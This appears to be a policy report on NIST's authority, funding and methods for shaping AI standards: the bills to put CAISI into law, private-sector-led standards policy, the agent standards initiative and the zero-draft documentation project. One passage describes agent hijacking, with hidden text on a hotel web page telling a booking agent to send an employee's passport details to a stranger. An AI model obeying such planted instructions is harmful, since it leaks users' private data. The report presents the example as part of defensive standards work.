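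This is why Lutnick could rename the centre and change its mission without asking Congress. According to CNA, he also invited two White House officials to help manage it in spring 2026. The centre has nevertheless kept working, and on 24 November it asked for public comment on a draft, as NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced. "Uplift" usually means how much an AI system adds to what a person could do without it, for example in making a weapon.

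### Bills to establish the centre in law

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, leads the House effort to give CAISI a basis in law. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports that he argues it is "unhealthy" for each administration to create a new agency, and that Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, also supports giving the centre a legal basis.

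Obernolte's *AI Security and Innovation Act*, H.R. 9363 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), has advanced furthest. As introduced in June 2026, it would create a Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST. The centre would have to evaluate frontier systems from American developers and foreign adversaries, support work on voluntary standards, and publish the results after consulting AI developers. It would have 180 days to define which systems count as frontier, and could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal limits on federal pay.

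However, the centre would have to evaluate American frontier models without any power to obtain them. It would depend on voluntary agreements, and a developer could legally refuse to hand over an unreleased model. The bill explicitly denies the centre's director any regulatory, rulemaking or enforcement authority.

The bill would also bar federal, state and local governments from using information that a developer gives the centre to regulate the activity it concerns. If a developer gave the centre an internal report showing that its model's safeguards often fail, a state regulator who obtained the report could not use it to regulate that activity. Developers might be more candid as a result, but the public would lose some protection. NIST's existing AI duties carry no such restriction.

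The House Science Committee approved the bill by 29 votes to none on 25 June. According to the committee's *Full Committee Markup*, members added work on standards for AI agents and on trends in AI systems that carry out AI research autonomously. Obernolte proposed amendments to raise the authorised funding from $20 million to $100 million a year and to remove the limit on expert hires, but withdrew both. The centre's legal basis would outlast the current presidential term but expire after five years.

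A bipartisan group of senators introduced a similar bill, S. 3952, in February 2026. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed* reports that the bill would authorise the centre to develop guidance and performance benchmarks, and create a testbed programme using the Department of Energy's national laboratories. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* adds that NIST would have to develop ways to detect AI-generated content and set up teams that attack AI systems to find their weaknesses. An earlier version cleared a Senate committee in 2024 but did not become law.

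The most ambitious proposal was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June 2026. It would have authorised $100 million a year for the centre for three years, while keeping its standards voluntary. Its binding rules would have required the largest developers to undergo independent audits twice a year and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, which is before a different committee, so Congress could establish the centre without regulating developers.

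None of these bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. In late November Obernolte still hoped to pass the legislation before the new Congress began on 3 January 2027, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. Any bill not enacted by then has to be reintroduced. Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress. The unanimous committee vote suggests that a new bill for the centre could win support from both parties, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cautions that divided government makes the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain.

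### Which limits need an Act of Congress

NIST would need a new law before it could compel a developer to submit a model for testing, delay a release or fine anyone. A president cannot grant these powers by executive order, because such an order can only direct agencies to use powers they already have. Other agencies may have such powers. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models from public access, but Congress has not given NIST authority over export controls.

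NIST also cannot make the AI RMF compulsory, because Congress specified a voluntary framework. Another body with its own authority can require people to use it, and a House bill introduced in May 2026 would require federal agencies to use it. Congress would also have to pass an Act to stop a future Secretary from closing the centre or to give it more money.

NIST could use the powers Congress has already given it to publish a demanding test for AI agents, recommend a maximum number of unauthorised actions, and name the models that exceed it when their developers have agreed to publication. Its leaders would have to choose to do this, and it would need enough staff. Developers could still ignore the recommended maximum.

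## Why US policy says the private sector should lead

Although NIST has the legal power to write AI standards, administrations of both parties have preferred that private bodies write them with NIST's support. A president could change this policy without Congress. The Obama White House set it out in a January 2012 memorandum. According to ANSI's *Memorandum Issued to U.S. Government Leadership on Federal Engagement in Standards Activities* (2012), officials called reliance on private leadership "the primary strategy for government engagement in standards development". The Biden and Trump administrations kept that position and applied it to AI.

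### What "private-sector-led" means

A standard is private-sector-led if private organisations propose it, pay for most of the work, decide on it and own the finished text. For example, a company that sells AI travel agents could offer a standards body its in-house test for counting unauthorised actions as a first draft. According to the White House's *United States Government National Standards Strategy for Critical and Emerging Technology* (2023), new standards often start with a proposal related to a company's own products. In the 1990s, the American chip company Qualcomm made the proposal that became the basis for all 3G mobile phone standards.

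The travel company would pay its own engineers to attend meetings and defend the draft, possibly for years, and its rivals would pay theirs. If the standard included a patented invention, the patent's owner could recover some of that cost through licence fees.

Standards bodies differ in who votes. *Bolstering American Leadership in Standards*, by two NIST officials (Evans and Leaman, 2026), distinguishes several models. In some bodies, individuals or organisations take part directly. In ISO, countries vote, so a foreign government institute may have as much say as ANSI. Consortia, which often form around fast-moving technologies, vary in their rules. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a treaty organisation whose members are governments, so the private sector leads there only in that companies supply many of the ideas.

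The standards body owns the finished text, and no federal agency has to approve it.

This policy uses "private sector" broadly. The Federal Register's *Request for Information on Implementation of the United States Government National Standards* (2023), in which NIST asked for advice on the 2023 strategy, defined the private sector as industry, universities and civil society organisations. A consumer group on the travel-agent committee would therefore count as private sector, as would the developer. But the developer has a product to sell and a much stronger reason to pay for a seat.

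### The 2023 strategy

The Biden administration published the strategy in May 2023. It was the government's first standards strategy for "critical and emerging" technologies, meaning those it considers significant for American competitiveness and national security. ANSI already had a strategy of its own for the whole standards system, and the White House intended the new one to complement it. The strategy has four objectives and eight lines of effort:

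| Objective | Lines of effort |
|---|---|
| Investment | Increase research funding; support standards that address risk, security and resilience |
| Participation | Remove barriers to private participation; improve communication between government and the private sector; increase American and allied influence in international bodies |
| Workforce | Educate and train people for standards work |
| Integrity and inclusivity | Cooperate with allies; broaden representation, especially from emerging economies |

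Agencies were mostly supposed to provide money and information and to clear obstacles. The Commerce Department had already cleared one such obstacle in 2022 by changing an export control rule. Under the old rule, an American engineer who explained a design to a standards committee might have broken the law if a blacklisted Chinese company belonged to the committee. The White House also wanted shorter visa waits for people attending important standards meetings in the United States.

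The White House said little about AI specifically. It listed AI as one of eight priority technologies and gave it a single sentence, on its promise and the need to develop it "in a trustworthy and risk-managed manner". None of the lines of effort is specific to AI.

The White House gave more attention to China, which it accused of using investment and economic pressure to win support for its proposals, steering work towards bodies where it has the most influence, and promoting standards through proxy companies regardless of technical merit. It supported these accusations with no cases or figures, but it did give evidence of American weakness. Americans held 10 per cent fewer leadership positions in ISO in 2021 than in 2016, and American participation lagged far behind in the ITU's standards arm. The White House took the election of an American to head the ITU as a sign that the decline was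 beginning to reverse, but one election there is weak evidence of a recovery in ISO, which is a different organisation.

The White House responded to a state-directed rival by reaffirming private leadership of standards rather than directing them itself, on the grounds that international committees should choose proposals for their technical merit. The argument was partly diplomatic, since the United States could hardly ask other countries to resist state direction while practising it. According to NIST's *National Standards Strategy for Critical and Emerging Technology (NSSCET) Release*, Laurie Locascio, then NIST's director, told the launch audience that the aim was not to exclude any country.

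### The 2024 roadmap and its results

In July 2024 the White House published an implementation roadmap, *U.S. Government National Standards Strategy for Critical and Emerging Technologies* (2024). Most of its immediate actions are for agencies to track, identify or consider something. They have no deadlines, and agencies are to take them only where they fit existing missions and priorities, so an agency could do very little and still claim to be following the roadmap.

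Under one of the longer-term actions, which is more useful for AI, the White House wanted agencies to help judge whether a technology is ready for standards. A field that lacks the basic science needs research, one that is moderately well understood is ready for frameworks and guidelines, and only a mature field is ready for a formal standards process. Testing of AI agents seems to fall somewhere between the first two levels, which would justify NIST in publishing guidelines before a committee writes a standard.

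The clearest result is a centre to help Americans take part in standards work. In October 2024 NIST awarded ASTM International $15 million over five years to run it. The centre can receive up to $6 million for the first two years, then up to $3 million a year if Congress provides the money and the centre performs well (Leaman, 2025, *Center of Excellence for Advancing Standardization for Critical and Emerging Technologies*). About 200 people attended its first workshop in May 2025, and by that September it had a director and a small core staff (ASTM International, 2025).

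In June 2026 Evans and Leaman reported that the centre had published surveys of standards work in AI, quantum technology and biotechnology, and the first version of an information hub. Training modules and a tool for judging readiness were still in development. They did not mention the pilot programme meant to speed up standards in selected technologies, so its progress is unclear. They also gave no figures on whether more Americans had joined committees or taken leadership positions, which was the strategy's purpose.

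Other agencies made smaller changes. The White House reported in 2024 that the National Science Foundation had revised its grant rules to encourage researchers to help develop standards. A university team studying how AI agents fail can now list work on standards committees among the benefits of its research. A new NIST programme funds its own staff's proposals on international standards, but the money comes from a budget increase for fiscal year 2023, which began before the strategy existed.

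### What the Trump administration kept

NIST was still collecting advice on how to carry out the roadmap in December 2024, six weeks before the Biden administration ended (NIST, 2024). The strategy and the roadmap are now on an archived White House website, and NIST has marked its *FACT SHEET* on the strategy as no longer updated. In their 2026 presentation, Evans and Leaman cited ANSI's strategy and President Trump's National Security Strategy, but not the 2023 strategy. The 2023 strategy appears to have little authority now, although the centre it led to is still operating.

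Part of NIST's role is set by statute and does not depend on the strategy. According to the same fact sheet, the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 made NIST a convener, leader and federal coordinator for international standards.

The Trump administration's main statement on AI is the AI Action Plan of July 2025. It contains several instructions on standards:

- NIST should work with industry to include AI in standards and practices for incident response, as ANSI's *White House Releases New AI Action Plan* (2025) reports. The incident practices of October 2026 are in keeping with this.
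- American officials should use their position in international standards bodies to promote innovation and "counter authoritarian influence".
- NIST should remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI RMF, according to the text of the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology points out, in CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*, that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation.

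The administration's worry about China is much the same, but its view of allies and international bodies has changed. The law firm Steptoe notes in *National Security and the AI Action Plan* that the plan criticises international AI bodies for burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, but calls for active American participation so that China does not fill the gap. Steptoe found it unclear whether the administration would try to start new standards work in these bodies.

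The plan also differs from the White House's 2023 position on how countries gain influence over standards. In 2023 the White House emphasised good proposals and fair committees. According to the plan's introduction, reprinted in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". If market size determines who sets standards, selling American models abroad is more important than sending engineers to committees. Both accounts can be partly true, because a committee is more likely to accept a design that many customers already use.

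NIST's current strategy, published in September 2025 and updated in March 2026, describes the American approach as "industry-led, market-driven, and voluntary". It keeps the goals of greater American participation, leadership in international bodies and better coordination between agencies. It omits allies, inclusion and civil society, which were all prominent in 2023. "Industry-led" is also narrower than "private-sector-led", at least by NIST's 2023 definition, because universities and consumer groups are not part of industry.

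ANSI has changed its position less. The new edition of its strategy, published in January 2026, reaffirms private leadership with federal support, according to NIST's *United States Standards Strategy Released* (2026). The State Department may be moving further away. *New Department of State Strategic Plan Calls for Radical Change* contrasts the department's 2022 plan, which aimed to place American experts in technical bodies, with a newer one that promises "increasing American influence and driving reform". The article presents the newer approach as threatening.

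### Whether the arguments for private leadership hold up

Supporters of private leadership mainly argue that companies have the expertise, that people adopt standards they helped to write, that a single international standard makes trade easier, and that the government saves money. Each claim is partly true, but most support involving companies more strongly than letting them decide.

The strongest argument for private-sector leadership is that companies have the expertise. Mobile phone companies understood radio networks because they built them, and no federal laboratory could easily have matched Qualcomm's knowledge of its own technology. Frontier AI developers likewise know things about their models that outsiders can only guess at. But companies do not always share what they know with standards committees. The White House acknowledged that firms may stay out of standards work to protect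 intellectual property and confidential information, especially in emerging technologies. For example, a developer that knows how its AI travel agent gets around access controls may not want to explain this to competitors.

Much of the relevant knowledge is also outside companies. Federal research contributed to Wi-Fi, the C programming language and mobile phone technology. By NIST's count, nearly 570 of its technical staff took part in more than 300 standards organisations. Measurement in particular benefits from people who have no commercial interest in the results. An international body needs measurements of how radio signals spread and interfere before it can allocate frequencies, and a Commerce Department laboratory supplies some of that research. A committee on AI agents would need the developers' knowledge of their products and a similarly independent source of measurements.

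The second claim is that companies will follow a standard if they helped to write it, because they will have had a chance to remove requirements that don't work and will know how to meet the rest. Mobile phones again provide good evidence, since rival manufacturers adopted common standards around the world. But the manufacturers also had a commercial reason, because a phone that couldn't connect to other companies' networks would be nearly useless. It is therefore difficult to say how much helping to write the standards contributed to their adoption.

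Companies may be less likely to help develop standards when they have little commercial reason to do so. The White House gave traffic signals as an example. The public benefits greatly if signals work together, but companies may gain too little to do enough of the work without public help. A test for whether an AI travel agent opens private files may have more in common with traffic signals than with phones, because it would cost the developer money and could make its product look worse.

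NIST's experience also suggests that companies can help write a document without having the final say. More than 240 organisations worked with NIST on the AI RMF. They could comment and argue as they might in a committee, but NIST decided what to publish. The AI RMF is undemanding, so it doesn't prove that companies would accept a strict NIST standard, but it does show that private leadership isn't the only way to involve the people who will use a document in writing it.

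The trade argument is that a company would rather pass one test accepted everywhere than a different test in every country. At the 2023 launch, Locascio cited an International Trade Administration estimate that international standards affect 93 per cent of global trade. The figure shows how widespread standards are, but not how much they increase trade, and some standards can restrict it. Evans and Leaman report concerns that European regulations are producing European standards that could disadvantage American companies.

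ANSI also warns in its *USSS 2025 DRAFT Public Comment* (2025) that standards will disadvantage American industry without strong American engagement. This is a good reason to take part in international committees, but it applies to government experts as much as to private ones. The ITU, for example, produces international standards and has governments as its members. Trade requires agreement between countries, and private leadership is one way to reach it.

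Finally, private leadership saves the government money. If NIST wrote every standard, it would need taxpayer-funded specialists in everything from bunk beds to quantum computers. Instead, companies lend their own specialists. The $15 million for the ASTM centre is small compared with the cost of replacing those specialists. But the government still pays for much of the research that comes before a standard, and everyone who wants a say in the standard pays the remaining costs.

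### Who can afford to take part

The cost of taking part affects who sits on a standards committee. A large AI developer can pay several engineers to follow a standard's development for years. A start-up may need its only security engineer to fix its product, and a civil liberties group may have nobody who can read the drafts. The White House noted that some companies spend their limited resources on more immediate priorities and that newer ones may not know they can take part. It did not estimate how many stay away for these reasons.

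Stakeholders who advised on the roadmap recommended funding for small companies, start-ups, universities, civil society, organised labour and affected communities. They also suggested more meetings that people can attend remotely. The White House included listening sessions with some of these groups among its immediate actions. A listening session gives a group one chance to speak to officials, without a committee member's ability to object to every draft and vote on the result.

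The ASTM centre is meant to help with this, and NIST's 2024 announcement named small and medium-sized companies among the groups it should bring in. So far the centre mainly offers information and training, which could help a start-up that doesn't know which committee to join but won't cover an engineer's salary for two years. Civil society groups are less likely to get help, since NIST's current strategy does not mention them.

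Charging for copies of standards adds to the problem, but the sales help pay for the standards body's work. Making every text free would require higher membership fees or public money. Higher fees would keep out more small members. Public money would avoid this, but it would reduce the savings that are supposed to be an advantage of private leadership.

### Where support would become leadership

NIST can pay for research, write a first draft and vote on the final version without taking the lead, as long as the committee is free to change or reject the draft. NIST would lead if it decided the final text itself, as it did with the AI RMF, or if it gave a committee money on condition that the standard included a particular limit.

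Earlier administrations allowed the government a larger role in some fields. In *Public-Private Standards Efforts to Make America Strong*, the Obama White House said the government could help speed up standards work on national challenges. Route Fifty's *White House* (2012) listed cybersecurity, health information technology, clean energy and the smart grid as fields where the government had participated "aggressively".

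The Biden administration went further on security, describing the government as "uniquely suited to lead standards development on topics of national security". Its example was standards that give emergency services priority on communications networks during a disaster. A phone company has little commercial reason to design such a system on its own, and the government knows which calls need priority.

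The White House did not say whether any AI standards fall under this exception. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon seems a good candidate, because the government holds classified information about such weapons that most companies lack. A test of whether an AI travel agent books the right flight does not seem to qualify. Tests of an agent's ability to break into computers are harder to categorize, since both intelligence agencies and private security firms have relevant expertise.

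NIST's current strategy has no similar exception. If NIST's director decided to write the weapons test and keep the final say over it, the director could point to the 2023 strategy as a precedent, but NIST no longer cites the policy of the administration that issued it. The director would probably need support from the Commerce Secretary or the White House, but not a new law.

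## What convening and seeding standards involve

NIST has five ways of influencing AI standards without deciding their final text. It convenes people who know the subject, measures AI systems, publishes guidelines, seeds standards bodies with drafts, and votes in their committees. It has much more control over some of these activities than others:

| Activity | What NIST controls | What others decide | What comes out |
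|---|---|---|---|
| Convening | The questions, agenda and invitations | Whether to take part and how much to reveal | Comments and shared terms, sometimes a guideline later |
| Measuring | The scoring and the handling of test data | Whether to submit a model, and what score is good enough | Results and test methods |
| Publishing guidelines | The final text | Whether to follow it | A voluntary document |
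| Seeding | The text until NIST submits it | Whether to take it up, and every later change | A proposal that may become a standard |
| Voting | Its own comments and vote | The outcome | A consensus standard, possibly not the one NIST wanted |

### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

The AI Agent Standards Initiative, which CAISI launched in February 2026, combines most of these activities. CAISI runs it with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, the National Science Foundation and other agencies. According to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, it has three lines of work:

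- helping industry develop standards for agents, and promoting American leadership in international standards bodies
- helping open-source communities develop and maintain protocols for agents
- doing research on the security and identity of agents.

NIST has the most control over the research. Research on identity for an AI travel agent might examine how an airline's computer can determine which employee the agent is acting for and how much the agent may spend. NIST can choose that question, do the work and publish the findings. But it can't make a protocol's maintainers adopt its solution, and a standards committee can vote against it.

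Much of NIST's early work was asking for advice. In January 2026, NIST published a request for information on agent security, asking about threats, technical controls and ways to assess them, as Collins (2026) reports in *NIST Requesting Industry Input on Security Risks, Safeguards for Agentic AI*. One of the threats is hijacking, in which an attacker gets an agent to follow instructions that its user never gave. For example, a hotel's web page might contain hidden text telling an AI agent that books travel to send an employee's passport details to a stranger.

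NIST received about 400 submissions, according to slides NIST (2026) prepared for its outside advisory committee in March. It also took comments until 2 April on a separate paper about agents' identity and authorisation, and planned listening sessions on what prevents particular industries from adopting AI. None of this advice binds NIST. The slides list guidelines on agent security among NIST's next publications, so NIST planned to issue its own advice while industry worked on standards.

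### The AI consortium

The consortium founded under the AI Safety Institute is NIST's largest standing group for AI work. Its members include Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, non-profit organisations, and state and local governments, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members*. An organisation joins by signing a cooperative research agreement that names every employee who will take part. Individuals cannot join, so independent researchers have to rely on public comment periods.

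When NIST renamed the group in May 2026, it shifted the emphasis to measurement, innovation and adoption, and divided the work among six task groups:

- a draft standard on AI testing
- tools for assessing the risks and effects of AI
- gaps in the science of evaluation
- weaknesses of generative AI that matter for intelligence analysis
- templates for documenting datasets, models, systems and tests
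- chemical and biological security, a restarted group from the original consortium.

NIST admits qualified applicants to the consortium on a first-come, first-served basis, whereas a consensus standards body would have to balance the interests represented. The consortium doesn't vote on standards, but it can affect them because two of its task groups work on material that NIST intends to turn into drafts or templates.

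In July, NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* said that activities would resume "in earnest" in August, which suggests that the consortium had not been very active for some time. By October it also had a Task Group 8, on the capabilities, monitoring and containment of agents, which was not among the six task groups announced in May.

In May, FedScoop complained that outsiders could not tell what the consortium had been doing, in an article that included no reply from NIST. The complaint was largely fair, although some of the consortium's work was public. In August 2025, NIST (2025) published ways of classifying the tools that agents use and credited the consortium with helping to shape them. One sorts tools by whether an agent can only read information or also change it, and by whether the agent's environment is trusted. An agent that searches the open web for research can do less damage than one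 that can also operate a computer.

The consortium's new rules could make its work harder to follow. Under the amended agreement, members may describe their participation publicly only in a paragraph written by NIST. They may repost NIST's announcements, but they must clear any opinion article with NIST before publishing it.

NIST has a plausible reason for controlling the wording, since a company could otherwise present its membership as government approval of its product. The prescribed paragraph states that NIST endorses no products. But the restriction covers far more than advertising. A member that thought a task group was designing a weak test for AI agents could object inside the group but would need clearance to explain the problem in a newspaper.

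### Tests and guidelines

NIST can measure an AI system without a committee's agreement, but it usually needs someone to supply the system. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes two ways to take part in the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation programme, which NIST announced in July 2026 to test models on sequestered data. Specialists can submit a dataset and a task and learn how leading models perform on it, while developers can submit a model and learn how it compares with others across several fields.

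The first tests are for models that handle images as well as text, on tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety. They could help a genomics laboratory choose a model, but they aren't designed to check whether an AI travel agent stays within its permissions. CAISI has worked on a closer problem, testing how easily attackers can hijack agents. It built a replica of Google's office software, used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files, and released improved test code. It also evaluates frontier models, sometimes before release, under voluntary agreements with their developers.

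NIST also works on how to interpret test results. *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* (Jamison, 2026) describes a NIST paper that separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on similar questions in general. Suppose an AI travel agent books 90 of 100 test trips correctly. Its accuracy on the test is 90 per cent, but an employer wants to know how well it would book other trips. If most of the test trips were simple return flights, the agent might do much worse on a journey with four stops. The NIST paper recommends statistical models that can estimate the uncertainty more precisely if the analyst sets them up correctly.

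None of this determines how many mistakes the employer should accept, and NIST's recent guidelines on testing also mostly concern method. In NIST AI 800-2, a January 2026 draft on automated tests of language models, NIST advises evaluators to begin by documenting what they want to measure and how they will use the results (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Input on Draft AI Benchmark Evaluation Guidance*). NIST is taking comments on SP 2400-801, its November draft on measuring uplift, until 22 February. It can reject any comment on these drafts.

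Sometimes the government asks NIST itself to help write a standard. The AI Action Plan calls for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres and names NIST among the agencies that should lead the work. The March slides describe a plan to hold a workshop, find the gaps in existing standards and draft a baseline standard with stricter additions. They don't mention submitting the result to a private committee.

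### From a NIST draft to a committee's ballot

NIST's work on documenting AI models is a good example of seeding because NIST has published each stage so far. The work is part of the AI Standards Zero Drafts project, a pilot that began in March 2025, in which NIST writes early drafts for private standards bodies to develop.

NIST first offered four topics, asked the public which to pursue, and picked two, documentation and testing. The other two were terminology for AI systems and technical measures against the risks of synthetic content, such as watermarks. NIST also adjusted its choices to reduce overlap with standards that committees were already writing.

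On 12 September 2025, NIST published an outline of the documentation draft. The *Extended Outline* (2025) already named INCITS/AI as the committee that would receive the finished text. INCITS is an American standards body for information technology, and its AI committee represents the United States in SC 42. The consultation closed on 17 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology opened consultation for proposed zero draft*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), which represents businesses, praised the process and backed industry-led standards.

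Dunietz, who leads NIST's AI standards group, explains in *AI Standards Zero Drafts* that NIST drew on listening sessions, written comments and the consortium. Outside organisations hosted the sessions, which took the place of a single large workshop.

The full draft followed in July 2026. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) provides templates that a developer can fill in to describe a dataset or model to the public. Comments were due by 16 September. Commenters have no vote on the text, so NIST can overrule all of them until it submits the final version.

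NIST used this control to limit the draft to datasets and models, leaving out the software around a model, such as filters that check its output. Amironesei and Dunietz consider documentation of whole AI systems less mature and leave it to later work, although they invite suggestions for widening the scope. A company could use the template to describe the model inside its AI travel agent, but the template wouldn't cover the access controls that keep the agent out of employees' medical files, even though a buyer worried about those files may care more about the controls than the model.

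Once NIST submits the draft, INCITS/AI must agree to propose it to SC 42, and it could refuse or ask for changes. INCITS's April 2024 participant list, *Artificial Intelligence*, contains 42 names, including Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia, two universities and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a non-profit. NIST is one of five federal agencies on the list. According to INCITS, the committee's four officers in May 2024 came from CertientAI, Google, Accenture and Microsoft. If the companies opposed NIST's draft, the federal members could not get it approved by themselves.

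SC 42 then has to accept the project. Each participating country has one vote, so the project can fail even with American support. If SC 42 accepts it, experts from other countries can rewrite the text before later ballots. NIST expects to contribute heavily but to be "just one voice among many", and it doesn't plan to maintain its own version. INCITS/AI represents the United States, so if NIST loses an argument in INCITS/AI, the American delegation could oppose wording that NIST wrote.

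A developer could still ignore the published standard. The draft uses "shall" for some items, as ISO standards do, but only a company that claims to follow the standard must include those items in its documentation.

Writing the first draft still gives NIST considerable influence, because committees usually find it easier to amend a draft than to start again. If SC 42 wanted the standard to cover whole AI systems, someone would have to write that part and persuade the other countries to accept it. NIST therefore probably has more influence over a standard's scope and structure than over individual sentences.

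NIST also votes on standards it did not start. NIST's November 2024 list of staff on outside committees includes Wo Chang as a participant in IEEE's AI standards committee and John Garguilo as secretary of its group on medical device communications. A leadership position can help a NIST employee influence the agenda, but other members can still vote for a different text.

### What convening has produced

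Convening has produced guidelines faster than standards. NIST invited Robert Saul, who manages Amazon Web Services' incident response team for customers, to speak at its May 2026 workshop on AI incidents (NIST, 2026). He argued that each phase of an ordinary response plan needs rethinking when the target is a model or an autonomous agent. ExecutiveGov reports that the October incident practices, which cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, built on the workshop. NIST and its partner agencies finished the document about five months after the workshop, without having to win a committee ballot.

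The documentation draft has taken much longer. When comments closed in September 2026, about 18 months after the project began, NIST still had to finish the text and submit it to a standards body. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation* (2026) describes the draft as the first document released in the pilot. The other draft, on testing, was still an outline in July. The project has not yet shown that it can speed up standards, because neither draft has been through the committee process that the project is meant to shorten.

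The effect of NIST's comments and votes is harder to judge. A published ISO standard doesn't normally identify who proposed each clause, so NIST's comments on SC 42's drafts show its effort but not how many of its suggestions the committee accepted.

The clearest example of a NIST text that became a published standard is ANSI/NIST-ITL 1-2025, which specifies how to format fingerprints, facial images and other biometric data so that one organisation's computers can read another's files. The FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and INTERPOL use it, according to Biometric Update's *NIST introduces spec to make biometric data exchange format machine-readable*. The standard dates back to the era of rotary phones and now runs to more than 600 pages, so its history is a poor guide to how long a first AI standard would take.

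NIST also had a larger role in the biometric standard than it would have in SC 42. Its Information Technology Laboratory is an ANSI-accredited standards developer, so it can run a consensus process instead of giving its draft to another body. Under the laboratory's procedures, which NIST (2025) updated in July 2025, it must send proposals to ANSI for at least 30 days of public comment. If the laboratory's accreditation extends to AI, NIST could use the same process for a test of AI agents without waiting for INCITS/AI and SC 42 to accept a draft.

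## Money, staff and buildings at NIST

NIST has the legal authority to do far more on AI standards than it currently has the resources to do. Its AI centre gets about $10 million a year from Congress, roughly an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. More than 700 people left NIST in 2025, and many of its laboratories are in poor repair. Responsibility is shared between Congress, which sets the budget, and the administration, which has frozen hiring. A president could end the freeze without a new law.

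### The budget and the share for AI

The main figures come from *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation that two NIST officials gave in March and updated in June. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and fiscal years begin in October of the previous calendar year. Earmarks are sums that Congress directs to named outside projects, so they don't pay for NIST's own research.

| Fiscal year | Total | Earmarks | NIST's laboratories |
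|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, enacted | 1,460.0 | 303.0 | 857.2 |
| 2025, enacted | 1,157.0 | 0 | 857.2 |
| 2026, requested | 831.9 | 0 | 707.2 |
| 2026, enacted | 1,847.1 | 663.2 | 843.9 |
| 2027, requested | 853.9 | 0 | 729.2 |
| 2027, House committee | 1,299.8 | 274.6 | 725.4 |

NIST's total budget is a poor guide to what it can do. The total rose by 60 per cent in 2026, but most of the increase was earmarks, and the laboratories received $13 million less than the year before. The House committee's bill for 2027 would give NIST much more than the administration requested, but slightly less for the laboratories. The extra money is mainly earmarks and $175 million for a programme the administration wants to end, which helps small manufacturers.

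For 2026 the administration asked for about $628 million less than Congress had provided in 2024, according to NIST (2025). Congress rejected most of the proposed cut to the laboratories. The administration proposed deep cuts again for 2027, but AI is the one laboratory programme for which it requested an increase. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* gives these figures for all of its AI work:

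| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027, requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget for AI | $51.0 million | $56.0 million | $73.0 million |
| Money committed or planned | $38.2 million | $70.0 million | $73.0 million |
| Staff positions | 81 | 93 | 127 |

In 2025 NIST committed only three-quarters of its AI money to salaries, contracts and other costs. The hiring freeze is a likely reason it did not commit more. NIST appears to have carried the rest into 2026, when it planned to spend more than that year's budget. A larger budget would not have helped much in 2025 if NIST could not hire people to use it.

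The proposed increase for AI would come with cuts to other work that AI standards depend on. Quantum research would lose 32 per cent of its budget, biotechnology 35 per cent, and cybersecurity and privacy 5 per cent. Testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon requires biologists as well as AI researchers, and designing a protocol that lets an AI travel agent prove its identity requires security engineers.

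### The AI centre and its British counterpart

Congress gave the centre $10 million in each of fiscal years 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. NIST's budget lists $11 million for 2026. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives a figure of about $15 million, which includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal fund for modernising technology.

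The 2027 request would raise the centre's budget to about $27 million. NIST would add 34 positions, including five AI evaluation scientists and two specialists in cyber attacks. Only one job title, "AI Standards Architect", mentions standards, and the increase includes just $95,000 for travel. About a third of the increase would go on pay and benefits, and most of the rest on research contracts, equipment and services. NIST expects the increase to double the number of evaluation reports it publishes on frontier models in 2027, from four to eight. The request is therefore mainly for testing, which could support standards later, but it would add few people to standards committees now.

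Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, has much more money than the American centre. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the centre's $10 million at about one-eighth of the institute's annual budget, which implies roughly $80 million. Transformer puts the centre's funding at $15 million and the institute's at almost six times that, or just under $90 million, so the two estimates roughly agree.

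The staff numbers are less certain. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) reports that the institute has grown to over 100 technical staff. Transformer estimates that the institute has more than three times as many staff as the American centre. If that ratio refers to technical staff, the centre has about 30. NIST gives a figure of 93 positions for its whole AI programme in 2026 but does not separate the centre's share.

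The comparison exaggerates the gap in some ways. NIST does much of its AI standards work outside the centre, and its whole AI budget for 2026 is about two-thirds of the British institute's. That budget also covers a lot of work unrelated to frontier models, so a fair ratio probably lies between one-eighth and two-thirds. These figures leave out spending by other American agencies that work on testing advanced models, including the National Security Agency.

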